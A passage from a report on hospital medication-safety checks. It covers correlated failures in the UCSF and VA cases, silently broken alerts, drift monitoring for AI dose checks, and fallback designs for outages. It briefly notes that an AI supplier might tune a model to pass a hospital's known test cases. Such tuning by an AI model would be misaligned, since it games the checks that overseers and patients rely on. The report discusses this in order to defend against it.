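| Pharmacist | The order and his recent request | He probably expected the corrected order to be right |
| Robot | The order | The number of tablets matched |
| Barcode scan | The order | The drug, dose and patient matched |
| Nurse | The order and the scan | The scan seemed to settle her doubt |

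The robot and the scanner both relied on the order, so they could not have caught the mistake in it however well they worked. The physician, pharmacist and nurse all believed the order was right. The physician and pharmacist thought they had just corrected it, and by the time the nurse saw it, several checks had apparently approved it.

Suppose each of the five checks would miss one overdose in ten. If they were independent, one in 100,000 would get past them all. But the robot and the scanner could not catch a wrong order, and the nurse deferred to the scan. That left the alert and the pharmacist, which together would miss one in 100, or one in ten if clinicians always dismissed the alert. In the beta-factor model, a wrong order is a common cause of failure for every check that relies on it.

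In the UCSF case, a person counting out the tablets instead of a robot might have questioned the number, but the nurse handled every tablet and still gave them. AHRQ PSNet describes another case, in which a nurse misread a correct order for 800 mg of phenytoin, a seizure drug, as 8,000 mg. The nurse gave that dose, which would have required 32 vials, and the patient died. A scanner that checked the number of vials against the order could have caught that error, but the same kind of check would have confirmed the UCSF overdose because the order itself was wrong.

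The hospital already had software that could flag a dose of 38½ Septra tablets, but staff had grown used to dismissing its alerts. A language model with information on the usual dose would probably have flagged it too, but a hard limit on tablets per dose, built into the robot, would have been simpler and harder to ignore.

### Wrong drug codes at Veterans Affairs

A single wrong order at UCSF got past the checks for one patient, but a fault in shared data can get past them for thousands of patients at once.

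The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses two electronic record systems because it paused the rollout of a new one after five sites. A patient may get a prescription at a site with the new system and later visit a site with the old one, so the new system sends a code for each drug to a shared database. When a physician at the second site orders a drug, the old system uses those codes to check for interactions, allergies and duplicates.

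The VA Office of Inspector General's *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* (2024) describes how a programming error attached wrong codes to prescriptions filled by the VA's mail-order pharmacies, which supply about 80% of its outpatient drugs. Some of the wrong codes dated from October 2020, but staff did not discover the problem until March 2023. Oracle Health, the supplier, fixed it for new prescriptions a week later. The VA then decided to let the older prescriptions expire by April 2024 instead of correcting their codes. The faulty data concerned about 120,000 patients, about 67,000 of whom had received care and prescriptions at sites with the old record system.

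Suppose the man with the clot is one of these patients and gets apixaban by post. A physician at a site that uses the old system prescribes a painkiller that raises the risk of bleeding. The software checks the painkiller against whatever drug the wrong code represents, finds no interaction and gives no warning. A language model that relied on the same codes would also miss the danger, and a pharmacist might too if the screen showed the wrong drug.

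Investigators then found that other information about drugs and allergies was missing, duplicated or wrong. The VA couldn't tell which patients this affected, so it treated about 250,000 as at risk. It also didn't know whether anyone had been harmed, so the case shows how far a data fault can spread but not how many injuries it causes.

The original tests had checked that the new system sent its data to the database, but not that the data were accurate when staff at old-system sites used them. As a stopgap, the VA told those staff to replace the automatic checks with a series of manual ones. The inspector general doubted that busy pharmacists could keep doing the manual checks.

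Data will have to pass between the two systems for some time. Briefly's *VA watchdog lists EHR modernization as a major management challenge* (2026) reports that the VA planned to bring the new system to 13 more sites in 2026.

### Using a different source of data

Both cases suggest that at least one check should take its data from a different source. For example, staff could weigh the patient again instead of relying on the recorded weight, or compare the order with the dose the patient says they take.

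A check that uses new data can be more useful than a very accurate one that relies on the same data as the earlier checks. In the illustrative pharmacy, 20 of the 33 errors that got past both the software and the pharmacist came from wrong weights, so a third check that used the recorded weight could catch at most the other 13. If the hospital instead weighed patients again and noticed only three-quarters of the wrong weights, it would catch 15 errors and let through 18, even if it caught none of the other 13.

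The new data have to be separate. Copying the weight from the record to a bedside chart adds no new information, and a nurse who reads the scale in pounds can repeat the original mistake. Asking "You take 38 of these, don't you?" primes the patient to agree, just as announcing a dose primes a second nurse. It is better to ask how many tablets the patient usually takes.

Patients are not a reliable source by themselves, because they forget drugs and some are unconscious or too ill to answer. But their mistakes are unlikely to match the errors caused by a software fault. The VA drafted a notice encouraging affected patients to review their medication lists with their clinicians, which would have provided an independent check. By September 2023 it had still not told some 250,000 patients of the risk, and the draft did not mention the data fault.

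When two sources disagree, the software should show both values and prompt someone to check which is right. If it replaced the old value with the new one, a careless reading on the ward could turn a correct dose into a wrong one. For an urgent drug, someone has to settle the question quickly, so a hospital might require a fresh weight only for drugs, such as heparin, where a wrong weight could cause serious harm.

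Utah's renewal pilot only partly follows this principle. The patient's bottle and the national dispensing record both describe what a pharmacy dispensed, so they may still agree after a physician has stopped the drug.

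## Finding checks that have silently stopped working

The VA's wrong drug codes went unnoticed for more than two years. Staff know at once when a whole system goes down, but a wrong code is a silent failure because its only effect is to keep a warning from appearing.

Physicians are unlikely to notice a missing alert, because most orders never trigger one. Even when the software in the illustrative pharmacy works properly, almost 8,800 of 10,000 orders produce no alert. A physician who sees no alert can't tell whether the software checked the order and found no problem or has stopped checking orders.

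### Four faults at a Boston hospital

In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four faults in the alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital. To estimate how many alerts each fault had suppressed or added, they compared the actual count with the number expected from normal periods.

| Alert | Fault | Duration | Effect | How it came to light |
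|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | Drug's internal code changed | Over 3 years | 9,774 alerts missed | By chance, in a demonstration |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone edited the rule by mistake | 850 days | 176,708 missed | Graphs of past alerts |
| Reminders of all kinds | Software upgrade | A few days | 859,182 extra | Users complained at once |
| Antiplatelet drug for heart disease | Drug classification service failed | 19 days | 69,592 extra | Users complained almost at once |

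(The paper's methods section credits the last two discoveries to an analysis of alert data, but its results section says that users reported them.)

Amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug, can disturb the thyroid, so the software reminded physicians to order a yearly thyroid test. In November 2009 the drug's code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the reminder rule. Patients already on amiodarone kept the old code and still triggered reminders. New patients wouldn't have triggered one in their first year even with a working rule, so the fault had no visible effect for a year. After that, the number of reminders fell slowly as new patients replaced old ones. In February 2013 the reminder failed to appear for several test patients when one of the researchers was demonstrating it.

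The team then graphed all 201 active alerts and saw that the lead-test alert had stopped in 2009 and restarted in 2011. Someone had added conditions on the child's gender and smoking status without saying which values should count, so no child could meet them. Someone else later removed the conditions, and neither person recorded the change. The automatic log of edits was also faulty, so the team had to restore old backup tapes to work out what had happened.

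The software upgrade was much easier to notice. Among other things, it produced a reminder to order a mammogram for a healthy two-month-old boy.

The counts overstate the number of patients affected, because one patient can trigger the same alert many times. The lead test isn't a drug check, but a careless edit could disable a dose rule in the same way.

### How often alerts break

Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the physicians who oversee hospitals' clinical software. Twenty-seven had experienced at least one malfunction, 19 of them at least once a year. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users, nine from ongoing tests, and six from reports on the alerts' performance. None was totally confident of catching every malfunction before it reached users, and 18 were "not very" or "not at all" confident.

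The respondents were volunteers from a mailing list, so the survey can't give a national rate. It probably undercounts silent failures, since users mostly report alerts that appear when they shouldn't.

In *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017) examined five years of alert records at Oregon Health & Science University. They found four confirmed malfunctions among 226 alerts, and neither users nor analysts had noticed the malfunctions. Another nine suspicious patterns remained unexplained.

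One of the four involved enoxaparin. The hospital wanted physicians to order it through a standard form that recorded who was managing the patient's anticoagulation. It put a dummy entry in the drug list, and choosing that entry triggered an alert that sent the physician to the form. In 2015, routine maintenance added the real drug to the list. Physicians chose that instead, and alerts fell from 60–100 a month to fewer than ten. In another case, staff switched off an influenza vaccine alert after each season and twice forgot to switch it back on.

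*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) reports similar faults across organisations and record systems, including problems with changed codes and software upgrades. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine more cases that arose from how software classifies the route by which a patient takes a drug. Some of these cases involved missing alerts.

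### Testing with fictional patients

Many US hospitals already run a test that can expose missing alerts. The Leapfrog Group, a nonprofit, offers it as part of a yearly survey. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) describes the test. Hospital staff enter fictional patients into their record system, with diagnoses and laboratory results. A clinician then orders dangerous drugs or doses for them and records every warning. Almost all the orders come from real cases in which a drug injured or killed someone. The test also includes some safe orders, and a hospital that reports too many alerts on those is disqualified.

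The table shows the average share of dangerous orders that the hospitals' software caught.

| Type of check | 2009 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, such as allergies and interactions | 69.8% | 85.6% |
| Advanced, such as laboratory results and diagnoses | 29.6% | 46.1% |
| All | 53.9% | 65.6% |

A twice-daily enoxaparin order for the man with the clot would need an advanced check, because his kidney results make the order dangerous. The true national figures may be worse, since hospitals that volunteer for a safety test probably care more about safety than most.

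Hospitals' current scores are harder to establish. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) puts recent scores at about 75%, but it cites two papers from 2020, including the one that found 65.6%. Leapfrog Group's *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide* (2026) reports that 90% of hospitals met the group's standard for electronic ordering in 2025, up from 66% in 2018. This is the share of hospitals that passed, not the share of dangerous orders they caught. Software can pass the test by catching as few as 60% of the errors, according to Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026).

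Co and colleagues show how much the detection of dangerous orders depends on each hospital's settings. They tested Medi-Span, a commercial drug database, with every alert switched on, and it caught 94% of the dangerous orders. Hospitals using the same database averaged 65.7% in 2018. The database caught every order that could kill a patient, while the hospitals caught 81.2% of these on average and at least one caught none. In 2024, scores ranged from 26% to 89% within a single group of 16 hospitals that shared a record system and a drug database.

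Two of the paper's authors work for Medi-Span's maker, which has an interest in blaming hospitals' settings rather than its product. Some of the gap reflects sensible choices, because switching on every alert would overwhelm clinicians with warnings. But staff can't tell from a low score whether the hospital switched off an alert on purpose or the alert broke, so they have to look into each missing warning.

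### How long a broken check stays broken

Engineers have a formula for equipment whose failures stay hidden until someone tests it. Suppose failures occur at a constant rate λ and staff test the check at intervals of τ. The chance that the check has failed by time *t* after a test is 1 − e^(−λt), or roughly λt when λt is small. The chance climbs from zero to about λτ, then drops back to zero when staff test the check and repair any fault. MathPages' *Average Product of Sawtooth Functions* plots this as a sawtooth, whose average height is half its peak. So

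share of time out of action ≈ λτ/2

In *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, Lundteigen and Rausand call this share the average probability of failure on demand. For a check that fails silently once every two years, the failure rate λ is 0.5 per year.

| Time between tests | Share of time out of action |
|---|---|
| One year | 25% |
| One month | 2.1% |
| One week | 0.5% |

The approximation is rough for yearly tests, where λτ is 0.5 and the exact figure is about 21%. Software that catches 80% of errors when it works would then catch about 63% on average.

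The formula assumes that staff repair a fault as soon as they find it. The antiplatelet fault in Boston lasted 19 days even though users complained almost immediately. A check that was down for 19 days once every two years would be out of action 2.6% of the time, far more than the 0.5% expected with weekly testing and immediate repair.

A single alert probably fails much less often than once every two years. Kassakian and colleagues found four malfunctions in 8,300 alert-months, or one per alert every 173 years. But at that rate, a hospital with 200 alerts would still have more than one malfunction a year, and if it tested them yearly, at least one would be broken a good part of the time. A language model that performs many checks is a greater risk, because one bad update could weaken all of them at once. No one seems to have measured how often this happens.

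A second check that can also fail silently helps, but less than it might seem. For two similar checks tested at the same time, the formula in *Shock model*, a web page on maintenance testing, becomes

share of time both are out of action ≈ (λτ)²/3 + βλτ/2

where β is again the share of failures with a common cause. With monthly tests and a β of 10%, both checks would be out of action for 0.27% of the time. More than three-quarters of that would come from shared causes, such as a changed drug code that both checks rely on.

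Frequent testing doesn't help if the test can't detect the fault. Rausand and Lundteigen warn in *Imperfect Proof-Testing* that such a fault may stay hidden for the whole life of a system unless a real emergency exposes it or someone completely overhauls the system. If weekly tests missed one type of failure in five, those failures alone would disable the check for an average of 21% of its first five years.

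### What can change in an AI system

A language model can get worse when its supplier replaces it with a new version, even if the new version scores higher on general benchmarks. A hospital can also cause the problem itself. Someone might delete the line about kidney function while shortening the model's instructions to reduce false alarms, much as someone in Boston broke the lead-test rule.

Other faults arise without any change to the model or its instructions. A new anticoagulant may reach the market after the model's training ended, and the hospital's reference documents may not cover it yet. Or the laboratory may rename its kidney test, so the result for the man with the clot no longer reaches the model. A fixed rule might then stop issuing alerts. A language model would probably still write a fluent review of his enoxaparin order, which makes the fault even harder to notice.

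Co and colleagues expect AI to vary more between hospitals than fixed rules do, and to drift as local data change. This is plausible, but they offer no measurements for medication. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review, cites a measured example from diagnosis, a COVID-19 model used for 19 weeks. The model scored about 0.70 over that period, ranging from 0.66 to 0.74, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

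### Rerunning a fixed set of test orders

The most direct protection is for staff to rerun a set of test orders with known answers after every change. Wright and colleagues recommend testing both existing and new rules in the live system after any change to the alerts and after major upgrades. They also recommend having someone other than the person who made the change do the testing.

For AI, the test should send fictional patients through the whole system, including the laboratory feed, because pasting a case straight into the model would miss a broken feed. Staff should run each case several times, since a model's answers can vary. The hospital should also rerun the cases on a schedule, because a supplier may change a model without saying so.

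The test set needs enough cases of each important kind. Suppose an update makes the model miss one in ten of the kidney-related dose errors it used to catch. If the set has ten cases of that kind, all ten would still pass 35% of the time, so the hospital would often see nothing wrong. With forty cases, all would pass only 1.5% of the time.

Test sets also go out of date. Leapfrog Group's *CPOE Evaluation Tool Instructions* (2025) describes new scenarios that reflect changes in clinical guidelines and in the drugs hospitals stock. Leapfrog gives each hospital a slightly different test to prevent cheating. A hospital could likewise withhold some of its test cases from the AI supplier, which might otherwise tune the model to pass them.

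### Charting the number of alerts

A control chart can find faults that no test case covers. Staff plot the number of alerts each week or month and investigate when it moves outside its expected range. For counts, the limits are usually set at the average plus or minus three times its square root. If an alert averages 80 a month, the count would normally stay between about 53 and 107, so a fall to fewer than ten, as happened with the enoxaparin alert, would stand out in the first month.

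Kassakian and colleagues tried control charts on the 154 alerts with a steady enough history. The charts flagged 18 of the 19 patterns that an expert had judged abnormal by eye, a sensitivity of 95%. They also flagged 44 other alerts, so only 29% of the flags matched the expert's judgement. Many of the patterns the expert judged abnormal had causes other than a malfunction, and only three of the 62 flagged alerts had a confirmed malfunction. Reviewing 62 alerts is still a manageable amount of work for five years of data.

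Charts are weakest for rare alerts, which may concern the most dangerous orders. If an alert averages nine a month or fewer, the lower limit is zero or below, so the count stays within the limits even if the alert stops appearing. The researchers also used other signals, such as eight points in a row on the same side of the average. By that rule, an alert that normally appears twice a month could be broken for eight months before the chart flagged it, whereas a test order would reveal the fault the same day.

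An AI model's total number of alerts may stay steady even as it raises more false alarms and misses more real errors. Separate charts for each type of error would help, as would a chart of how often pharmacists accept the alerts. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* links malfunctions to the overrides they cause, but a hospital can't rely on overrides alone because they can't reveal alerts that fail to appear.

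### Reading orders the AI has passed

Experts can also read a random sample of orders that the AI did not flag. Of the three methods, only this one checks directly for real errors the AI has missed, including kinds nobody thought to put in a test set.

A modest audit can reveal a large drop in a model's performance, though it can't measure a small one. Suppose the very good model described earlier silently goes from catching 95% of errors to catching 70%. A sample of 350 passed orders would then contain about six errors instead of one. If the hospital investigated whenever experts found four or more, it would detect the drop in about 85% of audits, and it would raise a false alarm in about 2% of audits of a model that hadn't declined. At a minute per order, each audit would take about six hours.

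The audit would detect fewer collapses if the experts relied on the same faulty data as the AI, so they should check the laboratory's own records for at least some patients.

Each error an audit finds can become a test case. *Longitudinal study of the manifestations and mechanisms of technology-related prescribing errors*, which covered children's prescriptions, used a similar method. Pharmacists took orders with errors that the ordering system had helped to cause and entered them in a test copy of the system to see whether it now guarded against those errors.

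### How many hospitals check

In a 2025 survey of US hospitals, 81% used some form of AI and 54% used it for clinical decision support (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*).

Fewer hospitals monitor their machine learning models after putting them into use than check their accuracy. According to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), 70.7% of hospitals that used machine learning in their record systems in 2024 had checked the accuracy of most or all of their models, up from 62.6% a year earlier, but only 58.1% monitored models after putting them into use. Also, 16.8% weren't sure who had developed their models, so they would struggle to learn of an update.

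Even 58.1% may overstate how many hospitals would notice a silent failure in an AI medication check. The figures cover all kinds of machine learning, including models that predict missed appointments. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* reports that the survey's evaluation questions cover predictive models but not language models. A hospital that looks at one report a year could also truthfully say that it monitors its models. The *Framework* review claims that most hospitals that monitor their models have no way to detect drift continuously, but it takes this claim from another source, and the same passage wrongly calls 47.4% a majority.

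None of these figures measures how many hospitals rerun test orders after a model update, chart the AI's alerts or audit the orders it passes. Leapfrog's test, which almost 3,000 hospitals took in 2024, is the closest thing to a national routine. Co and colleagues want hospitals to test AI prescribing tools in a similar way, at least once a year and perhaps more often. An annual test would be much too infrequent for a model that its supplier may replace several times a year.

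## Fallback when the system is unavailable

Staff have to switch off an AI check once they discover it has failed. The check may also be unavailable because the network is down or the supplier has withdrawn the model. Patients still need their drugs, so staff need another way to set or check the doses.

### Stop, simplify or hand over

A fallback can stop and sound an alarm, drop to a simpler automatic mode, or hand the task to people.

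Stopping is a suitable fallback for drugs that a patient can safely miss for a while. It is also suitable for most AI advice, as long as an alarm alerts the physician that the tool has stopped.

A simpler automatic mode suits treatment that has to continue when nobody is watching, such as insulin for a person asleep at home. It can also support a hospital pharmacy, which can keep checking orders against its table of maximum doses and dangerous drug pairs if the language model that reviews them goes down. The table alone will catch fewer errors than the table and model together, but it needs no extra staff.

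Handing work over to people suits tasks that need judgement and can wait, such as reviewing or renewing prescriptions. This fallback is rarely as safe as normal operation. In the illustrative pharmacy, a pharmacist who misses 10% of errors lets 10 through with the very good model's help and 50 without it. Five times as many errors would get through during an outage, even if the pharmacist worked as carefully as ever.

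Vasopressors raise blood pressure in critically ill patients, and some systems adjust the dose automatically from the measured pressure. If the pressure signal is lost, stopping the drug could be fatal within minutes, but a rate chosen hours ago may now be wrong. The best fallback is probably to hold the last rate that worked and call a nurse, who is usually close by in intensive care. *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*, a review, also includes alarms, fallback behaviour and a clinician's override in its outline of such a system.

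### When an insulin pump loses its sensor

Automated insulin delivery probably has the most fully engineered fallback of any medication system. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, an algorithm calculates the dose, and a pump delivers it without a clinician approving each dose. The algorithm isn't a language model, but both need a fallback for when their data stop arriving.

The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes the algorithm in the Omnipod 5, a wearable insulin pump. The algorithm normally recalculates the dose every five minutes. If it gets no sensor data for 20 minutes, it switches to a limited mode and delivers no more than the basal rate, a background dose programmed in advance. It does the same while a new sensor warms up. Full automatic control resumes when a valid glucose reading arrives.

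The basal rate is safer than either stopping or repeating the last command. Suppose a woman's basal rate is one unit an hour, and the pump was giving her three to bring down a high reading when the sensor failed. If it continued at that rate for eight hours overnight, she would get 16 units too many, which could kill her. If the pump had instead paused her insulin because her glucose was falling, a pause of eight hours could start her on the way to ketoacidosis. The basal rate may not be ideal in either case, but it is meant to keep her fairly steady when she isn't eating. The time limit also reduces the risk, because even if the pump repeated its last command for the full 20 minutes, she would get only about two-thirds of a unit extra.

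The basal rate doesn't cover meals, and without a sensor the pump can't respond if the woman's glucose falls. She then has to test her blood with a finger-stick meter, decide her mealtime doses herself, and reconnect or replace the sensor. She can also switch to manual mode, which follows a preset programme. FDA warns people in its summary not to use the system if they can't see or hear well enough to notice its alerts, because the fallback depends on those alerts.

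Two trial protocols describe a similar design in other equipment. In *Assessing the effectiveness of a 3-month day-and-night home closed-loop control*, the pump returns to preprogrammed insulin within 30 minutes of losing sensor data. In *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of 6-month day-and-night automated closed-loop insulin*, the pump also does this if the system's smartphone stops working or goes out of range. A phone that is out of range can't send the pump a command, so the pump has to switch without one. Designers of other systems should copy this feature because the fallback doesn't depend on the part that has failed.

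Both protocols add a backup in the pump that suspends insulin if glucose falls too low after the algorithm loses contact. But this backup also needs sensor readings, so a failed sensor disables both the algorithm and the backup.

In the main Omnipod 5 trial, 240 people used the system for about three months. Three had severe low blood sugar, which the summary does not attribute to the automated dosing. One child developed ketoacidosis, and the suspected cause was a failure at the site where insulin enters the body. A fallback that responds to missing sensor data can't help with that, because the sensor may still be working when insulin isn't getting through. The trial had no control group and tested the whole system, so it provides little evidence of how much the fallback contributes to safety.

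### What regulators and standards require

The US rule for these insulin controllers, FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022), requires manufacturers to show that safe therapy continues when the controller loses its connection to another device and when the connection returns. Their tests must cover events that happen while the connection is down, such as a blocked pump. The controller must also keep operating safely if it receives data outside the specified limits, and must log its commands, alarms, malfunctions and lost connections.

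The rule leaves manufacturers to propose their own fallback and time limit, and FDA decides whether the evidence is good enough. That seems sensible because the right choice depends on the equipment and the patient.

FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers devices that measure a patient and adjust treatment automatically, including some that give anaesthetics and blood-pressure drugs. Its recommendations are not binding, and it gives no specific advice on machine learning. According to RegDesk, a regulatory consultancy, the guidance defines a fallback mode as the mode a device enters when it stops operating because it has detected a fault.

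The international standard for such devices is IEC 60601-1-10, *Medical electrical equipment* (IEC, 2007). It covers how manufacturers analyse, design and test controllers of any type, including neural networks. It has clauses on alarms, logging and managing disturbances, and according to its introduction, classical methods of software validation may not be enough. Like the FDA rule, it mostly governs how a manufacturer develops and tests a device, so two compliant devices may fall back differently. ISO's catalogue entry, *Medical electrical equipment*, lists a second edition as in preparation.

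These documents don't cover a language model that suggests a dose to a physician, because it neither measures the patient nor controls a pump. Hospitals have some legal duties to keep backup plans, but they would have to write requirements this detailed themselves.

### Wrong readings that trigger no fallback

A device can fall back only from a fault it detects. If a sensor sends a wrong but believable value, the controller keeps running because nothing is missing or out of range. For example, according to FDA's summary, the drug hydroxyurea can make the Omnipod's sensor read too high, and the algorithm may then deliver enough extra insulin to cause severe low blood sugar. The only protection is a warning that people taking hydroxyurea shouldn't use the system.

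Wrong readings can be dangerous when they are believable, as a recent recall shows. In November 2025 Abbott Diabetes Care told customers to stop using certain FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors because they could show falsely low glucose levels. FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* says that by 7 January 2026 Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault, though the fault did not necessarily cause all of them.

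FDA warns that people who see a falsely low reading may eat too much carbohydrate or skip insulin they need. An automated pump would probably respond to the same reading by reducing insulin. Some people do connect these sensors to insulin devices, but FDA doesn't link the injuries to automated pumps. According to FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitoring (CGM) Sensor Recall*, some Libre 3 sensors in an earlier recall read too high, which could lead to severe low blood sugar, and Abbott had reports of two injuries and no deaths.

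The FDA advises users to test with a blood glucose meter when the sensor's readings don't match their symptoms. The meter provides independent data, but this advice works only if the user suspects a problem. The two trial protocols had a stronger safeguard. Participants did a finger-stick test before breakfast and the evening meal whether or not they felt ill, and recalibrated the sensor if its reading was too far from the finger-stick result (in the first trial, more than 3.0 mmol/L, or 54 mg/dL, above it). This requires two finger pricks a day, which many people use a sensor to avoid.

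Even a well-designed recall may not reach everyone. ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, ranks failures to communicate recalls of home diabetes devices fourth on its list of health technology hazards for 2026 (Betsy Lehman Center, *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026*).

### Giving medicines from paper

When a hospital's record system fails, staff manage medicines mostly on paper. Suppose a man with a blood clot is on a heparin infusion at the time. His nurse opens a read-only copy of the record, which the hospital stores separately and updates at intervals, and prints his list of drugs, doses and allergies. Physicians write new orders by hand. A pharmacist checks them against a reference book, and the nurse records each dose on a paper chart. When the system returns, staff enter the paper orders and doses into the electronic record.

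During an outage, every step offers less protection than usual. The backup copy of the medication record may not show that a physician lowered the heparin rate ten minutes before the failure. The scanner can't match a syringe to its order if the order can't be retrieved. Checking interactions by hand is slow. A patient on 13 drugs, the median number of orders in Ong and colleagues' vignettes, has 78 possible drug pairs. A pharmacist could reasonably check only new drugs against existing ones, starting with the high-alert drugs, but that still means 13 pairs for each new drug.

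Mehta, Sloss and colleagues (2019), in *A review of prescribing & administration errors*, counted errors after an unplanned outage in critical care at a London teaching hospital. Staff had transcribed prescriptions from an offline chart to paper. Among 47 patients, there were 26 medication errors and one missing allergy. Pharmacists had double-checked charts, but not consistently, because of when the outage happened. The study has no error count for a normal day, so we can't tell from it how many of the errors the outage caused. Still, printing the charts would avoid copying errors.

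### The CrowdStrike outage and ransomware

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Technicians had to repair each computer in person. A read-only copy of the record would not have helped if it was on a computer that received the update.

Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, measured the effect by scanning the internet connections of US hospitals that use Epic, a widely used record system. They detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals. Of the 1,098 disrupted services they examined, 239 directly concerned patient care, including systems for viewing records and scans. About 58% of outages lasted less than six hours, and 8% lasted more than two days. (The paper presents these as shares of services, but the counts fit the 553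 hospitals whose outages showed up in one type of scan.)

At 299 of the hospitals, the interface that lets outside software read patient records stopped responding. An AI tool that relied on this interface could have kept running normally on its supplier's servers while receiving no kidney results. A hospital should therefore treat missing data as a reason to fall back, even when the model is still producing answers.

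Tully and colleagues did not measure medication errors or injuries, and scans from outside can't show whether staff had found a workaround.

Outages from ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a hospital's data and demand payment, usually last much longer. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* puts the average downtime after a successful cyberattack at more than 24 days. *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion* describes attacks that shut down Hollywood Presbyterian Hospital for ten days in 2016 and disabled all the systems of Ireland's national health service in 2021. A printed drug list may be a good fallback for five hours, but most of the patients on it will have gone home after three weeks.

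Researchers have measured how system outages disrupt care much better than they have measured the resulting harm from medicines. *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* reports that nearly 75% of attacks on hospitals between 2016 and 2021 affected care, for example by diverting ambulances. It suggests that adverse drug events may become more frequent without electronic records, but gives no count. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* found little published data on harm to patients. A study cited in *Effects of Electronic Health Record Implementation and Barriers to Adoption and Use* found that operations took 10% longer during record downtime and that patients stayed in hospital 4% longer afterwards, but neither figure concerns drugs.

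The 26 errors in London are therefore the most direct evidence on medication. The lack of larger numbers isn't very reassuring, because a hospital in downtime also loses the electronic records that researchers would use to count its errors.

ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* ranks being unprepared for "digital darkness", a sudden loss of electronic systems and patient information, second among its hazards for 2026. The Betsy Lehman Center points out that the ranking reflects urgency, not how often or how severely a hazard causes harm. Misuse of AI chatbots ranked first, and the two hazards could easily combine. A physician whose usual dosing tool is down might ask a public chatbot on a phone. A downtime plan should list what staff may use when the tool is unavailable.

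### When a supplier withdraws a model

A hospital can lose a hosted model while all its own computers are working. The AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using it, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the model off for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension, with access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms to follow.

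Few hospitals, if any, would have relied on a three-day-old model to check prescriptions. But a supplier might have to withdraw a model with just as little warning after a hospital has used it for a year.

Anthropic's other models stayed available, so customers could switch to an older one. Switching can be risky for a medication check because the substitute may miss different errors or respond differently to instructions written for the first model. The hospital should run its test orders through the substitute in advance, and again whenever either model changes.

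A substitute from the same supplier may fail for the same reason, such as a network fault or a broader government order. A model on the hospital's own server, like the one in Liu and colleagues' study, avoids this problem but could go down with the hospital's other computers. Fixed dose limits stored in the pharmacy software would add protection if either model failed.

Staff also need to know when a substitute is in use. Since the relaunch, when a new cybersecurity safeguard on Fable 5 blocks a request, Anthropic has sent it to an older model, Opus 4.8, and notified the user. A dosing question should rarely trigger that safeguard, but the notice is worth copying because a pharmacist who doesn't know that a weaker model reviewed an order may trust the result too much.

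### Staff who have lost practice

Handing work back to people assumes they can still do it. A pharmacist who has let software calculate every heparin dose for two years may be slow or inaccurate without it. Losing a skill through lack of practice is called deskilling.

The closest studies of medication software don't establish whether using it causes a lasting loss of skill. Lyell and colleagues found that students missed more errors when faulty software failed to alert them, but the students were still using the software, so this was over-reliance and not a lasting loss of skill. In the Singapore study of 2.8 million prescriptions, doctors became more careful about risky combinations before any alert appeared, which suggests the opposite of skill loss. Outside prescribing, Gajos and Mamykina found that people learned when software gave them only an explanation, but not when it also gave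 them a recommendation.

The effect may depend on how much thinking the software leaves to the user. A physician who sees a warning after choosing a drug still gets practice in choosing, while one who is given the dose by a tool does not. This is a guess, because none of these studies followed clinicians who lost their software after relying on it for months. ECRI's *When Healthcare Systems Go Dark* warns that staff in an outage have to use unfamiliar processes without their usual tools, but it offers expert advice and does not measure lost skill.

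A hospital could run its own check for deskilling by testing how many planted errors its pharmacists catch unaided before it introduces AI, then repeating the test each year. Detecting a fall in the catch rate from 90% to 80% would take about 200 planted errors per round (5% significance, 80% power), or 20 each for ten pharmacists. The hospital could also hold regular sessions in which pharmacists decide before seeing the model's flags. This might keep their skills fresh, and patients would still have the model's protection.

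### Preparing and testing a fallback

A fallback needs a clear trigger, or staff will keep waiting for the system to recover. The Omnipod's trigger is 20 minutes without data. For an AI that reviews orders, it might be five minutes without a response, a failed test order or a missing laboratory feed. If the limit is too short, the system will keep switching in and out of fallback, but one that is too long will let orders through unchecked.

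Someone also has to be responsible for deciding when to switch the AI off. ECRI recommends defining roles and lines of escalation before an outage. For medication checks, the senior pharmacist on duty could have the authority to make that decision at any hour, without committee approval.

Each fallback also needs a time limit, because an arrangement that works for an afternoon may exhaust staff within days. A hospital that loses its AI review of orders, but not its record system, might use the following plan, in which the times are illustrative.

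| Time since failure | Fallback |
|---|---|
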